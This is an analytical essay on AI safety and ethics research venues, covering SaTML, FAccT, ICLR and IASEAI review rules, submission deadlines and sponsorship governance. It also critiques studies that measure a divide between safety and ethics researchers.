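SaTML's research papers present new work, while its systematization-of-knowledge (SoK) papers organize existing research or test a belief that many researchers share. If ten teams have published attacks on the same type of model, an SoK paper might show that eight of the attacks work only when the attacker can read the model's internal numbers. Those eight would not work against a model whose owner keeps those numbers secret.

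The idea for systematization of knowledge (SoK) papers came from IEEE S&P. Researchers there worried that their community published too many small results and, in the words of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *Systematization of Knowledge Frequently Asked Questions*, "seems to lose memory of things that have been done in the past". Some blamed the leading conferences for rewarding novelty and leaving nowhere prominent to publish an overview. CCS, one of the main security conferences, still refuses SoK and survey papers, but SaTML accepts them. *SoK Papers in IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* lists at least four for 2026, including one on how to train models with less personal data.

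Position papers argue for a view. In the first call, Papernot asked for opinions on "issues of broad interest to the computing community" and promised to treat controversial ones fairly. About a year and a half later, *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers* (Wagstaff, 2023) introduced a new track for papers with "a compelling perspective". Security researchers can now reach a much bigger audience with position papers at ICML, so this category no longer distinguishes SaTML as it did in 2022.

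### Early rejection and two weeks of discussion

Authors had to submit papers for SaTML 2026 by 24 September 2025. Each paper first gets two reviews. If these convince the chairs that it has no chance of acceptance, they reject it at once. Last year, they did this on 29 October. Authors can then submit the paper elsewhere six weeks sooner than if they had waited for the final decisions, and the committee doesn't have to write the remaining reviews.

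Two reviews are little evidence, though. Suppose each reviewer wrongly dismisses one good paper in five. If they err independently, both will dismiss one good paper in 25 (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). But two reviewers from the same small field may share a prejudice, perhaps against attacks that seem too simple, and then the figure could be much closer to one in five.

The remaining papers go on to a discussion, in which authors and reviewers exchange anonymous messages and authors can revise their papers. According to IEEE SaTML, the discussion ran from 19 November to 3 December, with decisions on 10 December. If a reviewer doubts that an attack would work against a stronger defence, the author can test it and add the result. The chairs can also offer a major revision to a limited number of papers, which go back to the same reviewers.

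ICML gives authors and reviewers less room for discussion. In 2026 it allowed a rebuttal from the author, a reply from the reviewer and a second response from the author, each of at most 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. That is enough to correct a misreading, but not always to settle a disagreement about what an attacker can do. SaTML's discussion is not unusually long, since ICLR's for 2027 also lasts about two weeks.

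SaTML has a less common rule for papers that another conference has rejected. Authors must attach the last set of reviews, unedited, and explain how they dealt with the criticisms. This makes it harder to submit a flawed paper to one conference after another until reviewers miss the flaw. It might also prejudice new reviewers against a paper that earlier reviewers simply did not understand, which is a kind of paper a specialist conference should want.

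SaTML and FAccT also have different rules on writing with language models. In its 2025 call for papers, SaTML encouraged authors to use any suitable tool, provided they took responsibility for every word and figure. FAccT forbids authors to generate text with a language model, though they may use one for grammar if they disclose it. In 2026, some FAccT reviewers suspected violations and spent time on enforcement that they could have spent on the research.

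### IASEAI's papers and AAAI Press

Authors submit a paper to IASEAI for peer review. If it is accepted, they upload the final version to a system run by AAAI, sign a copyright form and send the source files. AAAI's editors check the format, ask for corrections if needed, and then register a DOI, a permanent identifier that helps readers and search engines find the paper.

The result is an archival publication, so neither FAccT nor SaTML would accept the same paper afterwards. Its authors can still put a longer version in an online repository. AAAI leaves supplementary material out of the proceedings, so it recommends this for technical appendices and asks authors to link the longer version to the published one. Authors can also share their code, and they can choose a licence that lets anyone reuse the paper with credit if an employer or funder requires one.

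A researcher who wants to meet regulators at IASEAI but publish at ICLR might do better to present at one of IASEAI's workshops. Other venues would probably not count a poster or short talk at AIMII, the workshop on manipulation, as prior publication.

### Expert reviewers, and not enough of them

ICLR lists "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy" as one of 20 relevant topics for 2027. FAccT divides roughly the same subjects into six focus areas and recruits reviewers for each. In 2026, 100 of its 325 accepted papers were mainly about law and policy, moral and philosophical questions, or power and social practice. Most machine learning reviewers would struggle to judge the quality of a paper on liability law.

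This is evidence that specialist reviewers accepted work that ICML would probably have rejected, but it doesn't show that they chose the best of it. ACM FAccT's chairs thought many papers improved significantly during revision, though they were judging their own process. FAccT members surveyed by Laufer and colleagues had rated its interdisciplinary reviewing only middling.

The evidence for the risks is better. The 933 papers that reached reviewers in 2026 needed almost 2,800 reviews, and FAccT had 640 reviewers, an average of 4.4 papers each. The chairs had warned reviewers to expect as many as eight. A few reviewers and area chairs stopped replying, so the chairs had to chase them and find emergency replacements. The chairs admitted that the reviewer pool had not grown as fast as submissions and that keeping standards consistent across disciplines was a problem every year.

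The chairs want future reviewers to have no more than four or five papers each. At four papers each, the 2026 conference would have needed 700 reviewers who all did their work, only 60 more than it had. But the additional reviewers would need the right expertise, since a philosopher can't easily take over a paper on the statistics of audits. ICML can replace a missing reviewer from a much larger pool of people with similar training.

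A large pool does not guarantee careful reviews either. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that 398 reviewers broke rules on language models that they had explicitly agreed to. The rules barred some reviewers from using the models at all and allowed others to use them to understand a paper or polish a review. The 398 were reciprocal reviewers, who have to review because they or their co-authors submitted papers, and ICML rejected 497 papers connected with them. For 2027, FAccT similarly requires every author to sign up as a possible reviewer, and may reject the papers of those who don't. It also asks for previous reviewing experience, which should keep out some careless reviewers but will make the shortage harder to fix.

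### One safety paper and four deadlines

Suppose a researcher finishes a paper on 1 September 2026. She has found that language models refuse dangerous requests less reliably after a company trains them further on its customers' emails. She is considering submitting it to a NeurIPS workshop, SaTML, ICLR or FAccT. The table gives their dates, assuming that SaTML keeps last year's calendar.

| Venue | Paper due | First answer | Final decision |
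|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 workshop | 29 August (suggested) | — | by 29 September |
| SaTML 2027 | about 24 September | about 29 October (early rejection) | about 10 December |
| ICLR 2027 | 25 September | 5 November (reviews) | 16 December |
| FAccT 2027 | 3 November | 22 December | 23 March |

She has just missed the suggested workshop deadline, but each workshop sets its own and only has to send decisions by 29 September, so one may still be open. If so, she can combine it with any of the other three. NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival, and SaTML's rule against overlapping submissions covers only workshops with published proceedings. FAT* welcomed papers from non-archival venues in its first call, and mainstream conferences such as ICLR generally allow them too. Workshops may also accept papers under review elsewhere, as SeT-LLM, a workshop on trustworthy language models, did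 for its August meeting.

A researcher cannot submit the same paper to both SaTML and ICLR, because SaTML refuses papers that are under review at another conference. The deadlines are about a day apart, so she has to choose before seeing reviews from either. SaTML would give her reviewers who study attackers professionally. More people would see the paper at ICLR, but it would stay online under her name even if it were rejected.

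FAccT has a similar rule against papers under review elsewhere. If she chooses ICLR, her reviews will arrive on 5 November, two days after FAccT's deadline. To switch to FAccT, she would have to withdraw from ICLR before seeing them.

An author has little time to submit a paper to FAccT after SaTML rejects it. FAccT's abstract deadline is 27 October, and authors can register an abstract while they wait for another conference's decision, provided that the decision comes before the full paper is due. If SaTML rejects the paper on 29 October, the author has five days to rewrite it for FAccT. If SaTML doesn't reject it, the author must withdraw it from FAccT by 3 November.

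Five days would probably not be enough to revise her paper for FAccT, which excludes work without "deep engagement with the social components of computational systems". The paper is about a model's refusals, so she might need to interview the companies that retrain these models, or find out who gets hurt when the refusals fail. ICLR and SaTML could take the paper as it is, so they compete for it directly, while FAccT competes mainly for papers that already have a social component.

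A year earlier, she could have tried SaTML first, because FAccT's deadline for the 2026 conference was 13 January, about a month after SaTML's final decisions. She could have read the reviews and spent the holidays working on the social side of the problem. With the November deadline, an author rejected by SaTML or ICLR in December has to wait almost a year for FAccT or try another conference. FAccT's reviewers may therefore see fewer papers that were rejected elsewhere, but the conference may also lose some technical authors, who will send their best safety papers to ICLR in September and have nothing left to submit in November.

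## Who pays for a separate conference and who governs it

NeurIPS gives workshop organisers a room, microphones and live streaming, so they can hold the event with very little money. FAccT's organisers spent $786,500 on their 2022 conference in Seoul. *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023) sets out that year's budget. FAccT's Executive Committee had asked Barocas and Hildebrandt, both former general chairs, to examine whose money the conference should take.

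| Income | Amount | Spending | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | $365,000 | Travel and accessibility grants | $190,000 |
| One-off gift from an ACM fund | $223,000 | Catering | $130,000 |
| Registration fees | $187,000 | Fee to the ACM | $110,000 |
| | | Venue | $96,500 |
| | | Diversity scholars and community keynote | $80,000 |
| | | Event management | $55,000 |
| | | Invited speakers | $50,000 |
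| | | Streaming | $40,000 |
| | | Online platform and transcription | $35,000 |
| **Total** | **$775,000** | **Total** | **$786,500** |

Registration fees covered less than a quarter of the cost. The organisers spent slightly more on travel and accessibility grants than they collected in fees.

Barocas and Hildebrandt wanted fees to cover the conference's essential expenses, so that it could go ahead even if every sponsor withdrew. They put these expenses (the venue, streaming, online platform, event management and ACM fee) at $386,500, almost $200,000 more than the fees brought in. But the five items in their table add up to $336,500. The extra $50,000 equals the sum for invited speakers, which they count as an optional expense. The real gap was therefore about $150,000. To close it, the organisers would have needed to raise fees by 80%, assuming that nobody stayed away because of the price.

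The ACM covers FAccT's losses and keeps any surplus, so the organisers can't save it for later years.

### FAccT's sponsors and what they receive

Companies and foundations have both paid for the conference from the start. The funders in 2018 were the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, the MacArthur Foundation, Google, Facebook Research and H2O.ai, a software company. Young and colleagues list eleven sponsors for 2019, six of them foundations or other philanthropies and five of them technology companies.

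In 2022, seven of FAccT's ten sponsors were companies. They gave 71% of the sponsorship money, and foundations gave the other 29%. DeepMind, Amazon, Sony AI and Luminate, a foundation, gave $75,000 each, while the other six sponsors gave $65,000 in total. The foundations' contribution is a large share for a computing conference. Barocas and Hildebrandt cite a review by Klaudia Jaźwińska of 25 leading computer science conferences, in which no nonprofit or government science agency was among the ten biggest sponsors. The mix of sponsors may have changed since 2022.

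FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* sets five levels of support, from $10,000 to $75,000. FAccT thanks each top-level sponsor in the opening and closing remarks, displays its logo at the venue and on the website, and gives it eight free registrations. The sponsor also gets the contact details of attendees who have agreed to share them, which is useful for recruitment, although FAccT does not support recruitment events by sponsors. Barocas and Hildebrandt suggested a second opt-in list for universities, governments and civil society groups, so that rich companies would not have a head start in hiring.

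FAccT puts all sponsorship money into one fund. Sponsors cannot earmark their gifts and have no say over papers, speakers or committees. If they could earmark gifts, a company might pay for a tutorial on privacy software but not for a panel on when engineers should refuse to build something, and the programme would gradually fill with events that companies liked. A company that dislikes a panel can still give nothing the following year.

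The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs large conferences on language technology, adapted its sponsorship policy from FAccT's. ACL's first rule, on the independence of the programme, matches FAccT's wording almost exactly.

### The decision on Google in 2021

Timnit Gebru, a co-founder of FAccT who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, left the company in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell too, saying she had broken its code of conduct and taken confidential documents, according to Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts’ exit*. Mitchell was then a programme co-chair of FAccT, and the conference had just accepted the disputed paper.

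Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a member of the programme committee, tweeted that FAccT would pause its relationship with Google. Collective Action in Tech (2021) dates the decision to 26 February. Michael Ekstrand, the sponsorship co-chair, confirmed it the following week in VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship* (2021). He said the Executive Committee had concluded that having Google as a sponsor that year "would not be in the best interests of the community". Inside Higher Ed (2021) attributed the decision to the ACM, but in his statement to the same publication, Ekstrand also named the conference's own committee.

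The decision did not stop Google's researchers from attending or presenting papers, and DeepMind, which has the same parent company, remained a sponsor. Ekstrand would not say whether Google got its money back.

Other groups then reconsidered their ties to the company. In May, the organisers of Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021) condemned the dismissals and raised concerns about continuing to take Google's sponsorship. A group of Google employees had already asked conferences to refuse money from companies that retaliated against researchers.

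FAccT itself went further the next year, when its Steering Committee, a larger body than the Executive Committee, voted on possible sponsors for 2022 and rejected both Google and Meta. DeepMind gave the 2022 conference $75,000. Barocas and Hildebrandt feared that the committee would reject only companies that had recently been in the news, even if others had done much the same.

They nevertheless advised against detailed ethical criteria. If FAccT scored companies on human rights, a company that passed could advertise the result. They preferred to state that accepting money does not imply approval of a sponsor, and the current policy includes this disclaimer. But the organisers thank sponsors in front of the whole conference, and a company probably cares more about that than about the disclaimer.

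### Who decides which money to take

Under the current policy, the organisers tell the Steering Committee about a proposed sponsor and wait at least a week for objections. Two objections lead to a vote. The committee rejects the sponsor only if more than half of its members vote and a majority of the non-blank votes are against. With the 72 members listed in 2023, at least 37 would have to vote, and 19 votes against could be enough to reject the sponsor. If too few members vote, the Executive Committee can reject the sponsor.

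Of those 72 members, 18 had ties to companies that often sponsored conferences. Seven had ties to Microsoft, which gave $5,000 in 2022, less than any other sponsor. A company can therefore have many people involved in FAccT's decisions without paying much for the conference. Barocas, who worked at Microsoft Research, acknowledged his own conflict of interest in the review.

He and Hildebrandt recommended that nobody vote on a company that employs or funds them, or on its direct competitors. The voting rules in the current policy don't include this restriction, though the ACM's general rules on conflicts of interest may cover some cases. They also wanted to limit each sponsor to 20% of the sponsorship money. In 2022, each of the four largest sponsors was just over that limit, at 20.5%.

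### The argument about corporate capture

Young and colleagues argued that technology companies use FAccT to certify their commitment to ethics, and that their presence marginalizes people harmed by algorithms. Some respondents to the survey by Laufer and colleagues had similar complaints about industry.

Their main example is a 2021 FAccT paper on Pymetrics, a company whose program scores job applicants by comparing their answers with those of successful employees. Christo Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University checked the program against an American guideline on hiring. For each group g, such as women, the guideline compares the group's selection rate with the highest rate of any group:

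rate(g) / highest rate ≥ 0.8

If an employer selects 50 of every 100 men, it should select at least 40 of every 100 women. Pymetrics met this standard in an audit that it had paid for and whose scope it had limited. Four of the paper's eight authors worked at Pymetrics, including its chief executive. Wilson was on FAccT's Executive Committee when the conference accepted the paper.

The published paper disclosed the payment and the limits. FAccT's reviewers probably knew much less, since they did not know who had written it. Young and colleagues accepted that an independent team might have reached the same result, but doubted that anyone would have submitted the paper if the program had failed. This is the strongest part of their case. Suppose ten companies pay for audits, five programs fail, and only the audits of the other five are published. Even if every paper were accurate, the proceedings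 would make hiring programs look far safer than they are. Reviews of drug trials have similarly found that company-funded studies are more likely to favour the company's product.

They also said that Pymetrics had used FAccT's acceptance of the paper to market its program as "independently audited". The company web page they cite is dated May 2020, about ten months before the 2021 conference. It shows that Pymetrics advertised the audit, but is poor evidence that the company used FAccT's name to do so.

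Young and colleagues wanted the ACM to build a public register of research funding across computing, because individual researchers often don't know where their laboratory's money comes from. They also wanted FAccT to pay activists to join focus groups about what the conference could offer them, and suggested that activists and advocates might even become a majority of participants. Finally, they wanted open debates in place of what they saw as a false consensus, an idea they took from the political theorist Chantal Mouffe.

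FAccT had already begun to require more disclosure. In 2022, authors had to name any direct funding, and FAccT's *Funding Sources Disclosure* encouraged them to give details. Since 2023, they have had to describe each funder's role in designing the study, collecting and analysing the data, and approving the manuscript. This description would show readers how much control a company like Pymetrics had, but it would not have helped reviewers, because authors add it only after acceptance.

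The usual reply is that industry researchers have data and know how companies use their programs. The Pymetrics audit also supports this, since Wilson's team could read the company's source code, which an outsider could not. Young and colleagues recognised that people in computing value such access, but objected that it often comes with a confidentiality agreement that bars researchers from publishing some of what they learn.

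This reply is a better defence of including industry researchers than of taking industry money. In 2021, FAccT refused Google's money but continued to include its researchers. Barocas and Hildebrandt defended industry sponsorship by arguing that it works like a tax on the companies causing many of the problems. They doubted that foundations were much purer, since many spend fortunes made in industry and invest in the same companies. They also worried about taking grants that civil society groups needed more.

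### SaTML and IASEAI

SaTML's organisers receive money and oversight from the IEEE, as well as support from universities and research institutes. The Schwartz Reisman Institute in Toronto co-sponsored the 2024 meeting. The University of Copenhagen hosted the 2025 meeting, and several sponsors funded grants to help students and postdoctoral researchers attend (Sanyal, 2024, *Registration Now Open for SaTML 2025*). The research institute BIFOLD supported the Munich meeting.

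Companies also help pay for SaTML. Robust Intelligence's *Takeaways from SatML 2024* (2024) names the firm, which works on AI security, as a sponsor of the Toronto meeting. The firm's interests are less awkward for SaTML than Google's were for FAccT, because a firm that sells protection against attacks benefits when researchers publish new attacks. It might not welcome a paper showing that its own product did not work. It is unclear how much of SaTML's budget comes from companies.

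IASEAI relies on philanthropy. The OECD hosted IASEAI's free 2025 conference, which presumably saved much of the cost of a venue. The Future of Life Institute recommended $1.85 million in general support for the association (*International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, 2025). It recommended another $1.95 million in a 2026 grant notice of the same title. The first grant alone was more than twice what FAccT spent on its 2022 conference, though IASEAI also has to pay for policy work all year.

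Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* also includes the association. Impala, a database of nonprofits and a less reliable source, lists a 2024 grant from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

General support lets the association choose how to spend the money, as FAccT's common fund does. But a single donor of this size has more influence than one of ten sponsors, because the association would have to cut its plans if that donor left. The donor also has views on the subject. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and has campaigned to slow AI development, was listed on IASEAI's steering committee. A researcher who thinks fears of catastrophe are exaggerated might trust this arrangement no more than Young and colleagues trust Google's.

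### More independence than a workshop?

A separate conference can refuse a sponsor, as FAccT did, but the organisers of a NeurIPS workshop cannot, because NeurIPS chooses the sponsors. After reports linked its sponsor Huawei to a system for detecting Uighurs, NeurIPS said it would revise its sponsorship policy, according to VentureBeat.

But a workshop needs little money, so its organisers may worry less about sponsors. Young and colleagues' model for a more radical FAccT included Resistance AI, a workshop held at NeurIPS in December 2020. Its organisers accepted a poem, a comic and an illustrated parody of Google-sponsored research. They did not have to pay for a whole conference's catering or travel grants, though NeurIPS could have rejected their proposal the next year.

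FAccT's organisers gained the right to refuse sponsors, but each refusal now costs the conference money. At the 2022 level of income, making up for the loss of one $75,000 sponsor would mean raising registration fees by 40% or cutting travel and accessibility grants by about the same proportion. Either choice would hurt students and people from poorer countries most.

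## Where safety and ethics papers appear, and who writes them together

FAccT, which fairness researchers founded in 2018, could have drawn fairness papers away from NeurIPS and ICML, since NeurIPS does not also publish FAccT's archival papers. But people may also have written papers for FAccT that they would not otherwise have written, and those would not reduce the number of papers at the older conferences.

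Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve venues. Nine of the venues are general: the three mainstream ML conferences, AAAI, and five venues for research on language technology. The other three, FAccT, AIES and SaTML, are dedicated conferences.

To find the papers on safety or ethics, they first searched for 114 safety terms, such as "loss of control" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". They tested the search on 225 papers they had already sorted by hand. It found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but it also flagged 41% of the unrelated papers as safety and 56% as ethics. They therefore used a language model to classify the nearly 12,000 papers the search had found, based on whether the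 title and abstract showed safety or ethics to be the main subject. This left 6,442 papers. Two people checked 120 of the model's classifications; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

| Venue | Papers collected | On safety or ethics | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT | 890 | 814 | 91% |
| AIES | 583 | 535 | 92% |
| SaTML | 130 | 112 | 86% |
| NeurIPS | 15,407 | 1,038 | 6.7% |
| ICLR | 10,599 | 602 | 5.7% |
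| ICML | 7,979 | 406 | 5.1% |
| AAAI | 14,137 | 779 | 5.5% |
| Language venues | 52,604 | 2,156 | 4.1% |

The three dedicated venues published 1,461 of the 6,442 papers, or 22.7%. The general venues published the rest, and NeurIPS alone published more than FAccT. But nine in ten FAccT papers are relevant to safety or ethics researchers, compared with about one in fifteen at NeurIPS. The mainstream ML conferences can therefore seem to these researchers to have little of their work, even while publishing most of it.

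Roytburg and Miller's count omits NeurIPS and ICML 2025, whose proceedings had not yet reached the databases they used. NeurIPS published 5,286 main-track papers that year and ICML published 3,330, according to *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026). At the rates in the table, including those papers would add about 525 on safety or ethics and lower the dedicated venues' share to 21%. The count probably omits AIES 2025 too, since Silva and Oduro found 184 more AIES papers over the same years. Including that meeting as well would bring the share back to about 23%.

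ICLR's figures look odd. The keyword search picked out 13% of NeurIPS papers but only 6% of ICLR papers, although the two conferences publish similar work. The language model then rejected almost half of those NeurIPS papers but only 11 of the 613 from ICLR. If the search missed many relevant papers at ICLR, the dedicated venues' true share is lower than 22.7%.

### Safety papers and ethics papers

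Ethics papers appear at dedicated venues far more often than safety papers do. Silva and Oduro used a language model to sort 69,290 main-track papers from ten conferences, including FAccT and AIES but not SaTML. They found 97.1% of safety papers at general conferences, compared with 65.8% of ethics papers.

The ethics conferences' share of ethics papers fell from 40% in 2020–22 to 32% in 2023–25. The general conferences grew faster, but this explains only part of the fall. If the proportion of papers about ethics had stayed the same at each kind of conference, the share would have fallen only to about 37%.

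Research on race, by contrast, is concentrated at the ethics conferences. Silva and Oduro found 254 papers that focused on race, and 55% of them were at the three ethics conferences in their collection, which published only 2.5% of all the papers. About one in 12 papers at the ethics conferences focused on race, compared with about one in 600 at the general ones. Some of this work may have moved to FAccT from the general conferences, but ICML might never have accepted much of it.

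The choice of venues can also distort comparisons between the fields. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares 1,780 safety papers from many sources with 1,775 ethics papers only from FAccT and AIES. By Silva and Oduro's figures, this sample omits the roughly two-thirds of ethics papers that appeared at the same conferences as most safety work. Such a comparison probably makes the two fields look further apart than they are.

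Counts of conference papers also miss a good deal of research. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched for work up to 2019 on safety, ethics and AI policy. Of the documents they found, 47.7% were conference papers and 39.9% were journal articles. They added that many interesting ideas about safety appeared only in preprints or on blogs.

### Did the general conferences publish less after 2018?

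Neither of the large counts begins before 2020, so they can't show what happened when FAT* and AIES started. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), part of a yearly collection of AI statistics, has figures for NeurIPS from before and after. By subtraction, NeurIPS had about 10 main-track papers on fairness and bias in 2017, the year before the first FAT*, then 16 in 2018, 36 in 2019 and 71 in 2022. Workshop papers on the subject rose from 24 in 2017 to 109 in 2018 and 310 in 2022.

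Almost every subject grew at these conferences, however. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) gives 1,206 papers at five large AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, so a subject that only kept its share would have grown tenfold. Fairness increased its share of the NeurIPS main track at least between 2020 and 2022, when the number of fairness papers almost doubled, from 36 to 71, while the track as a whole grew by 41%.

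The latest edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), covers the wider subject of "responsible AI", which includes privacy, fairness, transparency, security and safety. Its yearly counts come from a keyword search of papers at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, FAccT and AIES. The table's totals for all papers at these conferences come from Silva and Oduro, so the shares are approximate.

| Year | Responsible-AI papers | All main-track papers | Share |
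|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 329 | — | — |
| 2020 | 489 | 5,417 | 9.0% |
| 2021 | 644 | 6,253 | 10.3% |
| 2022 | 696 | 6,646 | 10.5% |
| 2023 | 992 | 8,580 | 11.6% |
| 2024 | 1,278 | 11,738 | 10.9% |
| 2025 | 1,521 | 15,945 | 9.5% |

These counts include FAccT and AIES, but most of the growth came from other conferences. In 2025, about 8% of papers at each of the four general conferences were on responsible AI, or roughly 1,200 in total. Even if all 329 papers from 2019 had appeared at those four conferences, their total on the subject would have more than tripled by 2025.

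Stanford HAI describes the share of responsible AI papers at the general conferences as flat since 2019, but its figures for individual conferences vary widely. The previous edition of its report, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), shows the share falling from 13.8% to 9.0% at NeurIPS between 2023 and 2024, and rising from 3.4% to 8.2% at ICML. Two similar conferences are unlikely to have changed so much in opposite directions in one year, so the keyword search used to identify the papers may partly explain the changes. The search also found responsible AI in only 67% of FAccT's papers in 2025, so it probably misses relevant work elsewhere too.

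The general conferences publish far more of this work than they did in 2018, and it takes up about the same share of their programmes as in 2020. They might have published even more if FAccT had never existed. In Roytburg and Miller's data, the general venues published 4,981 papers on safety or ethics, and the dedicated venues published 1,461. If the general venues had accepted all of those as well, they would have had 29% more. They would surely have rejected many, and some authors would not have written theirs without FAccT, so the real loss was probably much smaller.

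### Who writes papers with whom

Researchers can publish at the same conference for years without ever working together. Roytburg and Miller therefore also examined how often safety and ethics researchers wrote papers together. They first gave each paper a score:

score = s / (s + e)

Here s is the number of safety terms in the paper and e is the number of ethics terms. A paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.75. They found 2,874 pure safety papers (a score of 1), 2,959 pure ethics papers (a score of 0) and 609 mixed ones, or 9.5%. Some terms are very general. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", so an ethics paper might count as mixed because it describes how a program was tested.

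Roytburg and Miller then scored each author by combining the scores of that author's papers. They drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together. Homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group, was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

Out of every 100 links, about 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 join one of each. Safety researchers are involved in 64 of these links, and 47 of those 64 join two safety researchers, which gives the 73.5%.

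If co-authorship links had formed without regard to group, about 51 in 100 would still have joined members of the same group, because each group has roughly half of the connections. So the researchers do write mostly with their own side, but 83.1% exaggerates their preference for doing so, because Roytburg and Miller used the same papers to label the researchers and to identify the links between them.

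Suppose everyone writes two papers, half of all papers are about safety, and people choose their co-authors without regard to subject. When two people write a safety paper together, that paper is half of each person's work. If a coin toss assigns a group to anyone with one paper of each kind, each of them has a three in four chance of ending up in the safety group. The chance that both end up in the same group is 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, even though nobody preferred co-authors from their own group. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels among authors, but shuffling breaks the connection between labels and papers, so the comparison can't correct for this problem.

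Roytburg and Miller also describe the 83.1% as collaboration between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, which can't be right. Exclusively safety researchers have no ethics terms in any of their papers, and exclusively ethics researchers have no safety terms, so if one of each wrote a paper together, at least one of them would become mixed. The 17 links between the groups must involve mixed authors, whom Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned to whichever side they were closer to.

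### Is it a schism?

Roytburg and Miller call the divide a "schism", but 51% of the authors in their network are mixed, while 27% have written only on safety and 22% only on ethics. An author counts as mixed after a single mixed paper, so the 51% figure needs some caution. If one paper in ten is mixed, roughly 40% of people with five papers would have at least one by chance. Many of the mixed authors may therefore have touched the other subject only once. Still, half of the regular authors have used the vocabulary of both sides, which makes it hard to describe the field as two separate camps.

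They also measured how many steps separate pairs of authors. A co-author is one step away, and a co-author's co-author is two. The table shows the share of pairs connected within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. Roytburg and Miller think this confirms the schism. But only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs are connected within five steps, so by the same test ethics researchers are even more cut off from each other than from safety researchers. They may work in smaller groups that have little contact, such as a law school in one country and a sociology department in another. Safety researchers seem more tightly connected, which makes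 them easier to reach from anywhere in the network. By seven steps, safety–ethics pairs no longer differ statistically significantly from the average for pairs within a group.

Another argument for a schism is that contact between the fields depends on very few people, but nearly all of this concentration comes from a few people having a great many co-authors, which is normal in science. Roytburg and Miller found that 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers pass through the best-connected 5% of authors, about 230 people. (In their abstract they attribute a similar figure to 5% of papers, but the figure in their table is for authors.) When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the figure is still 86.4%, so the split between the fields explains very little of the concentration.

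They also removed the 100 best-connected authors and found that the paths through the top 1% vanished, which they took as a sign that contact between the fields is fragile. But the top 1% is only about 46 people, so the 100 removed should include all of them. The same paths also vanished in the networks with shuffled labels.

When the researchers removed the 400 best-connected authors, homophily rose to 90.7%, so these authors had written more than their share of the papers that connect the two groups. A safety researcher who wants to meet someone in ethics could ask one of them for an introduction.

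Researchers in the two fields also treat each other in more varied ways than the word "schism" suggests. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identified four: open confrontation, ignoring each other, working side by side on separate problems, and critical attempts to connect the two fields. Co-authorship doesn't distinguish the first three, because none of them produces a joint paper.

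### Did separate conferences cause the divide?

Roytburg and Miller write that separate conferences, funding and university departments sustain the divide between safety and ethics research. This may be true, but they did not test it. Their data begin in 2020, two years after FAT* and AIES started, so they can't compare collaboration before and after. If separate conferences keep people apart, ethics researchers who publish at NeurIPS should write with safety researchers more often than those who publish at FAccT, and papers written by both groups should be rarer at dedicated venues. Roytburg and Miller could have checked this, but they combined all the venues into one network.

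More than three-quarters of the papers on safety and ethics appeared at general venues, where researchers from the two fields could have met. If sharing a conference were enough to get them to write together, they would probably do so more often. However, people are unlikely to meet by chance at a conference as large as NeurIPS.

People also usually choose their co-authors long before they choose between conferences such as FAccT and ICLR. A doctoral student writes with her supervisor and others in her laboratory, and a company's safety team writes with the company's engineers. A conversation at a conference poster can lead to a later collaboration, but conferences influence co-authorship less than sharing an office or a grant does.

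Researchers on the two sides also disagree about what matters most. According to *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), they were already hostile to each other by January 2020. Those who worked on current harms called long-term concerns an overblown distraction, and some of those who worked on long-term risks thought their problems dwarfed all others. Roytburg and Miller describe a similar complaint about distraction, and another from engineers, who find it hard to turn a demand for justice into a change to a model. People are unlikely to write papers with someone whose research they consider a distraction, whichever conference they attend. AIES gave value alignment and bias equal time in 2018, but the argument continued.

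The causation could also be reversed. People who already worked separately may have chosen different conferences because each offered reviewers who understood their work.

### Joint tracks at IASEAI

Roytburg and Miller want IASEAI, which was set up to cover both safety and ethics, to bring researchers from the two fields together. They note that even IASEAI's call for papers tends to list safety and ethics in different tracks. They propose joint tracks, workshops and meetings for doctoral students that require technical researchers and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both sides. They also suggest shared tests in which a model would have to resist jailbreaks and treat different groups of people fairly at the same time.

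The shared tests are a good idea whether or not there is a schism. Suppose a company adds a filter that stops nearly all jailbreaks but also blocks many harmless questions written in African American English. A safety researcher who tests only jailbreaks will report a success, and a fairness researcher may find the problem a year later, when the filter is already in use. Stanford HAI cites recent studies in which training a model to do better on one aspect of responsible AI consistently made it worse on others, so such conflicts may be common.

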